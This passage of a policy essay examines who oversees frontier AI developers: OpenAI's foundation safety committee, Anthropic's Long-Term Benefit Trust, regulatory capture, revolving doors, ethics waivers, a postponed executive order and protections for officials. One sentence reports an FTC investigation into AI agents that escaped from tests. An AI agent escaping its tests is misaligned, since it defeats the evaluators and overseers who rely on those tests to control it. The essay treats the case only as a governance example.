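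The Foundation also had a year to add a director who didn't sit on the commercial board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, and he joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the company did not want a docile committee.

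The rest of the Foundation's board is less separate from the business. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the commercial board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the memorandum. If the business defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the commercial directors, but most of the Foundation directors voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

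The Foundation also has a financial stake, even if a director does not. OpenAI valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion in October 2025. A delay that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would have cost the Foundation about $6.5 billion that it could have spent on charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

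Kolter has interests of his own. According to Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, he co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI and has a role at the engineering company Bosch. A security company might gain from stricter safety rules but might also seek frontier developers as customers, so it isn't obvious which way this would push him.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release unless the committee steps in. If the committee is too busy, divided or badly informed to act, the release goes ahead. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has failed to use its veto when it should have.

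### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, lets outsiders choose directors rather than stop releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has five trustee seats. Anthropic says the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share, Class T, which carries votes but no claim on profits.

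The founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then, trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

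The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does little if a trustee can move straight into a job that comes with shares. A cooling-off period would be a simple way to close that gap.

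The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, so they can choose all three, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the same filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise managers and replace directors, but they can't block a model themselves.

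A four-to-three majority is fragile. Suppose the three directors chosen by the founders always side with management, and each of the trust's four directors has an 80 per cent chance of voting to stop a dangerous release. If they decide independently, the chance that all four will vote to stop it is only 41 per cent. If one of them is a friend of the chief executive and has only a 40 per cent chance of voting to stop it, the figure falls to 20 per cent.

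An empty seat is worse because it can take away the trust's majority. In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, so the trust's directors could not outvote management until someone filled the seat. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

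Anthropic also limits the trust's choice of directors. For one "designated" seat among the four, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors on a nominating committee. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* An executive can therefore help challenge the trust's choices.

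The employee vote resembles what happened at OpenAI, except that the staff now have a formal role. Employees may know better than anyone whether a director is competent, but they may also own shares whose price would fall if that director delayed a model.

Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, and loops found no way in the charter for shareholders to override the trust, so any such power probably lay in the agreement. Since the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) has concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says any change would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. Both can be right, because the rules protect the trust well against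 outside investors but less well against the founders and employees acting together.

Mowshowitz also calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, who has, was a trustee until April 2024. In October, the board's own safety and risk committee had two members: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and a former finance chief who later served as a White House official. Both have run large organisations but would need help to judge a disputed test result. Such committees will soon also have to review compliance with the White House accord.

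### What research on independent directors has found

Most large US companies have a majority of independent directors. These directors don't work for the company and have no significant business or family ties to its managers, but they may own its shares. Bhagat and Black (2002) compared more than 900 large companies and found that those whose boards were more independent did not perform better in the long run.

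Independent directors seem to change some decisions. Weisbach (1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Beasley (1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that hadn't, and found that the companies without fraud had more outside directors. Honest managers may be more willing to appoint outsiders, so this doesn't prove that the outsiders prevented fraud.

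Directors are less independent when they have social ties to the chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009) studied the boards of the largest US companies and looked for such ties, including a shared university, military service or home region. By the usual definition 87 per cent of the boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62 per cent when the researchers counted social ties. The boards without these ties paid the chief executive less and were quicker to dismiss one who performed badly.

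How directors are chosen also matters. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) found weaker oversight at companies where more of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office, even if those directors were formally independent. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) found that financial analysts who joined the boards of companies they had previously covered had been unusually optimistic about those companies and less accurate than their peers. The companies may have chosen them without seeking flattery, since people naturally think well of those who agree with them, but they still got directors who met every test of independence and already shared management's view.

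However, distance from management can leave directors less informed. In a theoretical paper, Adams and Ferreira (2007) argue that a chief executive tells a friendly board more, because a strict one may use the information against him. OpenAI's directors in 2023 complained that their chief executive had withheld information from them.

These studies measure profits, pay, fraud and dismissals, so they can't show how often directors stop a profitable but dangerous product. They do support having someone other than the chief executive choose directors, as Anthropic does with its trust, and asking candidates about their friendships as well as their shares.

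### Information, staff, tenure and a veto

Outside directors can act only on the information they receive. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that had to add outside directors because of new US rules. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where they couldn't. Frontier AI is plainly a business that outsiders find hard to learn about.

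Boeing's board had the same difficulty. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued its directors, nearly all of whom were outsiders, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly, and had no channel for receiving employees' warnings. An AI board could avoid this by getting test reports directly from the people who ran the tests. The outside reviews that Anthropic's trustees can request, and the unredacted report that Transluce will give OpenAI's committee, are steps toward this.

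Directors also need people who work for them. In 2023, when OpenAI's outside directors were deciding whether to fire the chief executive, they relied heavily on accounts from two executives who reported to him. US law lets a listed company's audit committee hire its own lawyers and accountants at the company's expense. Lawmakers could give AI safety committees a similar right to hire engineers, who could repeat a test if a director doubted the result.

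Directors can lose their security of tenure years after it was agreed. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The brand later decided to stop selling in the occupied West Bank, and when Unilever sold the Israeli business in 2022, the board sued Unilever. In late 2025 the brand's new owner introduced term limits and other rules that forced out the chair. A legal expert who compared OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement with it if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

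Anthropic's trustees are fairly safe from managers, because only fellow trustees decide whether to renew their terms. But a trustee who often disagrees with the others could lose their seat within a year. Longer, non-renewable terms would protect dissenters better.

Overseers who veto a decision also have to withstand the reaction. In October 2025 the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk disagreed with the company's board about how quickly to replace directors, and the chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave. The foundation had about three-quarters of the votes, its control had been well known for decades, and no rival offered to hire the entire staff. The foundation was also trying to make the company more competitive, so shareholders had less reason to resist than if it had stopped a profitable product.

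An AI company's board can't prevent employees from leaving for a competitor, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. It can make halting a release less of a shock by writing down in advance which test results would require it, and by having investors and employees acknowledge those rules before they buy or accept shares. A law would help more, because if Microsoft had needed to meet the same safety standard as OpenAI, employees could not have avoided that standard by moving there.

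### Directors with nothing to lose

Directors with no stake in a company may not oversee it carefully. A director who attends eight meetings a year for a fixed fee loses little if she skims the safety report. Beasley found less fraud at companies where outside directors owned more shares, which suggests that a stake can make directors more attentive. But directors may also prefer to buy shares in companies they trust.

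Owning shares doesn't guarantee that directors will be attentive either. Enron's outside directors received much of their pay in stock, yet they waived the company's code of conduct so that its finance chief could run the partnerships that helped hide its debts. Directors could instead be required to record that they have read the full test results, and could lose their seats if they haven't read them.

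It is harder to say who such directors should answer to. Shareholders can vote out ordinary directors, but disinterested ones are meant to be hard for them to remove. Critics of OpenAI's old board complained that three unelected people had almost destroyed an $86 billion company. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees at Anthropic is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

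Lawsuits are only a partial remedy when directors fail to hold a company back. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation's shareholders can sue if its directors fail to balance its purposes, but members of the public harmed by that failure cannot. The lawyers who helped to design Anthropic's trust wrote that the company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce it, but those are the people the trust is supposed to restrain (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). Even a successful lawsuit may cost directors nothing. Boeing's directors settled a lawsuit for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

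OpenAI's committee is better placed in this respect, because attorneys general can enforce the agreement on the public's behalf. But they can't easily judge whether the committee is doing its job while its decisions stay secret. Six months after each launch, OpenAI could publish whether the committee had reviewed the model, what changes it asked for and how each member voted. That would reveal few trade secrets, and it would give directors with no financial stake a reason to protect their reputations.

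## What if the overseers are officials with political or private interests?

Attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises about its safety committee, and several proposals would let officials license, assign or re-check AI auditors. But careers, friends and bosses can also influence officials' judgment. Some officials may hope to work for a developer, and others may answer to a politician who wants good news.

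### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained why industries tend to get their way. Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million to one company and cost 330 million Americans about 30 cents each. The company will hire lobbyists, but very few people will write to a senator over 30 cents. Stigler also argued that companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors, so a captured agency may be too strict with newcomers as well as too lenient with large firms.

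Companies can capture the officials who oversee them without bribing them. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it. An agency that gets most of its information from companies may hold back criticism to keep the information coming. The US testing centre, for example, depends largely on developers choosing to share their unreleased models.

Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook by picking up the views of people they admire or meet every day. The law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". An ethics form would not reveal the problem, because an official can honestly come to believe that safety tests are pointless bureaucracy. Finally, an industry can bypass the agency and persuade a minister, who then tells the agency what to do.

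An official's decisions can depend on whom they answer to, even when they aren't looking for a new job. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied US banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained their leniency.

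### What the revolving door does to officials

Critics call the movement of people between an agency and the industry it oversees the revolving door. The US patent office is a good place to study it because examiners in the same technical field have little control over whose applications they get. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied over a million decisions and traced examiners who left to join law firms that file patents. These examiners had granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

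The examiners had also granted patents more readily to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that the patents were worse. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that examiners went to work for the firms with the best inventions.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than the others. The exception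 was lawyers based in Washington, some of whom seemed to have gone easy on defendants.

A law firm wants to hire someone known for winning and can see who wins in court, but a patent examiner's generosity is visible mainly to the firm that benefits. Neither study assigned jobs at random, but together they suggest that the prospect of a later job does less harm when outsiders can see good work. A government tester who finds a hidden flaw in a model and publishes the finding might get a job offer because of it. Because the US testing centre no longer publishes its research, its staff are now more like the patent examiners.

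### What US ethics law requires

The main rule, a criminal law in section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars officials from taking part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. It also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a company with which they are discussing a job. The rule applies to a policy aimed at one industry, but generally not to a broad policy that affects many groups.

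An official with a conflict of interest can step out of the decision (recusal), sell the investment (divestiture), or get a waiver. The law lets full-time officials postpone the tax on such a sale. The person who appointed the official can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity.

Special government employees get looser rules. They can work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365, and private employers can keep paying them, as the Office of Senator Warren (2025) explained in a letter. This lets a government hire a scientist for a few weeks without making her give up her career, but it works less well for someone who shapes policy for a whole industry.

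US cooling-off rules mostly limit lobbying. Former officials may never represent a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one or two years after leaving. But a senior tester could still leave the government on Friday and join a developer on Monday, as long as she stayed out of that developer's cases while negotiating the job.

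Banning officials from taking a job with a developer after they leave government would help more, but a short ban leaves most of the temptation. If a developer pays an extra $500,000 a year and the official expects to work there until five years after leaving government, a one-year ban cuts the gain from $2.5 million to $2 million. The ban would also not cover other kinds of moves, such as that of Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who planned to leave in June 2026 to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*).

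Section 208 doesn't apply to the president or vice president. The usual argument is that they can't recuse themselves from the duties the Constitution gives them.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was a special government employee and remained a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures.

In March 2025 the White House gave him a waiver to work on cryptocurrency policy. He and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House concluded that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies, less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, were too small to affect his integrity. But a small percentage can still be a lot of money, such as $38 million for someone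 with $1 billion invested.

A second memo, in June 2025, indicated that Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and were meant to let him profit from his position. According to Fortune (2025), a *New York Times* investigation concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit from the job, but he denied this.

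Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts of interest. The crypto waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, left the final decision to the White House, which only had to consult the ethics office. The Lever noted that the president had dismissed that office's director a month before the White House issued the waiver.

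The sales helped because they removed the stakes most directly affected by rules for frontier developers. The remaining investments could still benefit from light regulation, for example if start-ups want quick access to new models, but nobody has shown that these investments changed a particular decision. Sacks appears to believe what he argues. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But a sincere belief can still be biased, and neither a waiver nor a list of holdings can show how much his investments influence his opinion.

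Critics also questioned how long he had served. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July 2025. The White House counted only the days he worked in the role, and Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and California to stay within the limit. He left the post in March 2026.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

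In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to find dangerous flaws in software, the White House drafted an executive order on AI testing. Under the draft, developers could choose to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that morning.

Sacks called Trump that day to object, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. So did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models. Sacks had earlier indicated he could accept the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which cites the *Washington Post* and *Politico*. He reportedly came to fear that voluntary testing would become mandatory in practice and that a later government might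 abuse it.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, and the calls may not have been decisive. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. According to Semafor, the callers had allies among the president's economic officials and the vice president's staff. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios.

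OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft, so the industry was divided. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Sacks praised it for forbidding a new licensing system (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The earlier draft had also ruled out compulsory licensing, so the clearest change was the shorter review.

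Ethics law does little about an episode like this. Musk and Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in the order, but section 208 doesn't cover private citizens. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's science council, whose members include Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead. Presidents need to hear from the people their rules affect, but the government could publish a list of who contacted the president or his staff about a draft order, so the public could see whether anyone had argued the other side.

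The signed order could also lead to the kind of capture Stigler described. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the confidential rules for reviewing models. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller rivals.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance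 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump asked the group both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the public. These goals will sometimes conflict, and all the group's leaders answer to a president who strongly favours the first. The United States once gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar pair of jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Congress split them in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened safety.

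Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no budget or legal authority of its own. But its members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped from tests, while the Force negotiates with the two developers over their safety commitments. Even if the investigation is fully justified, Ferguson could be tempted to go easy on companies that cooperate, and METR could worry that the FTC will treat it more harshly if it writes a report the White House dislikes.

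Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and lobbied against state AI laws. Having worked there isn't the same as having a current financial stake, and someone from the industry may spot a company's weak arguments faster than a career official would. But that person is also more likely to share the industry's outlook. A task force would have less of this problem if its leaders included a consumer advocate or an independent scientist.

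### The UN's scientific panel

An international body is harder for one government to control, but its members can have private interests too. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, they serve three-year terms and come from universities, companies, charities, governments and international organisations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026).

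From the start, some governments and researchers had doubts about the independence of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel's preliminary report left unclear how the panel understood, secured and demonstrated its independence.

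In September, *Byline Times* reported that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The acknowledgement is important, but it doesn't show that the ties affected the panel's findings.

Clearer rules would have helped. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments couldn't agree on how the AI panel would set its procedures, so the document that established it left this out. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, lets its member governments decide on rules about conflicts of interest, but it adopted its policy only in 2011, 23 years after it began, when an outside review had criticised the lack of one. That policy distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest, so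 a scientist who has warned about climate change can still take part. The AI panel could adopt a similar policy much sooner.

### Speed, credit and military advantage

An official with no investments can still want a particular answer. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. He has called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". A government tester who finds such a danger would contradict the president as well as delay a product.

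Donations can create political motives too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump still postponed a testing order that OpenAI supported, so the gift doesn't seem to have given the company control of policy. But other officials may hesitate to offend a large donor.

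Military goals can make governments lenient with a useful product and harsh toward a company that limits its use. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. In March a federal judge blocked the designation on the grounds that it was retaliation for protected speech, according to PPC Land. Michael, now a vice chair of the Force, led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations.

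The dispute shows that a government can use safety powers to punish as well as protect. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the June order gives the head of the NSA too much freedom to choose which models to examine. He feared the government could use this power against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

Leaders who want to move quickly may have good reasons, since a delay can leave hospitals without a useful tool or let a rival country get ahead. Their testers still need to be able to tell them the risks. During the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission tested nuclear bombs in Nevada and assured people who lived downwind that they were in no danger. Many later developed cancers linked to radiation. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up payments for the victims. The commission's officials had a motive to play down the fallout even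 without a financial interest, because they believed the country needed the tests.

### Loyalty tests

Politicians can also avoid unwelcome findings by choosing who will do the work, without ordering anyone to hide anything. Suppose half of 100 qualified candidates would publish a result that embarrassed the president. A loyalty test rejects 80 per cent of those who would publish it and 20 per cent of those who would not. That leaves 10 who would publish and 40 who would not, so the share who would publish falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

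In 2025 the US personnel office added an essay question to many federal job applications on how the candidate would advance the president's policy priorities. Unions objected that it was a political loyalty test. The office said it wanted people committed to serving the public, and later told agencies that applicants could skip the question. An elected government can fairly ask policy staff to carry out its programme, but someone who tests whether an AI model can attack a power grid doesn't need to have a view on it.

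Officials chosen for loyalty may also be less competent. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) compared federal programmes using grades given by the George W. Bush administration. Programmes run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career officials, although the appointees had more education on average. The career officials had more experience in their agencies. Presidents may send appointees to agencies that are already struggling, so the difference may not be entirely the appointees' fault.

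### Why the executive can't vet itself

Security vetting can find a junior tester with hidden debts, but it can't restrain the people who control the vetting. In 2019 Tricia Newbold, a White House security official, told a House committee that her superiors had overruled staff and approved clearances for 25 people. The White House could do this because a president has the final say over access to secrets. Presidents can also withdraw clearances from critics, and courts are reluctant to second-guess the decision.

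The same problem affects ethics rules. The White House decides whether its own advisers' conflicts of interest matter, and the president can dismiss the head of the ethics office it has to consult. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A judge later found that he had broken that law but didn't order the government to reinstate the inspectors general.

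If the president wants a model released, he or she has a reason to ignore its dangers, which is a problem if the model's tester answers only to the president. Vetting testers more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the president would choose who did the vetting and what they looked for.

### Protecting officials who bring bad news

Fixed terms make it harder to replace all the overseers at once. If a commission has five members and one five-year term ends each year, a new president could not appoint a majority until the third year. Many US commissions also limit how many members can come from one party, so that at least one member has a reason to object when the majority hides a problem.

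These protections work only if a president can't dismiss members at will. In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress require a good reason for dismissing FTC commissioners. But in 2025 Trump dismissed two commissioners without such a reason, and the Court let one dismissal take effect while it considered the case. An American AI regulator would be unwise to depend on that requirement alone.

Splitting the appointment between Congress and the president spreads the power further. The head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, serves a single 15-year term. Leaders in Congress recommend candidates, the president nominates one, the Senate confirms the choice, and only Congress can remove the person. The office's staff could check whether the government's AI tests were honest, but they couldn't block a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can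 remove may not carry out the laws.

Publishing findings by a fixed deadline would help without creating a new agency. The testing centre could release its main results within 30 days of a launch and send secret details to congressional committees. If officials wanted to withhold a result for security reasons, an inspector from outside their department could check those reasons. Publication would also let testers build a reputation for finding problems, as SEC lawyers can in court.

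Courts are better at stopping unfair punishment than unfair leniency. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had harmed it. A member of the public who thinks officials were too easy on a developer would usually struggle to prove a direct injury. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has also presumed that judges shouldn't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

Legislatures can investigate overseers for leniency, but they have political interests too. *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (Kriner and Schwartz, 2008) found that Congress generally investigates the executive more when the president belongs to the other party. Giving the minority party the right to request documents and call witnesses would make oversight depend less on who won the last election.

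### The cost to democratic control

All these protections make officials harder for voters to control. A president who promised faster AI development has a mandate that a commissioner with a long fixed term lacks. If an independent regulator wrongly blocks a useful model, voters can't remove the person responsible.

Independence from politicians doesn't guarantee independence from industry. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) compared US states and found that household electricity prices were lower where voters elected the regulators. Appointed regulators may get less public attention, which makes it easier for industry lobbyists to influence them. But an elected regulator may keep prices too low to pay for maintenance, and an elected AI regulator might favor popular products over safe ones.

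One compromise is to protect the people who measure the danger and let elected leaders decide how much danger to accept. Independent testers would report how often a model succeeded in simulated attacks. A minister could still approve its release, but would have to sign the decision and publish the reasons so that voters knew who was responsible.

Measurement and judgement are hard to separate completely. In the release decision with two disputed test runs, the model was over the limit only if those runs counted. An independent tester who reported only one figure would effectively have made the minister's decision. Reporting both figures, with the reasons for and against counting the runs, would leave the decision to the minister, whom voters can remove.
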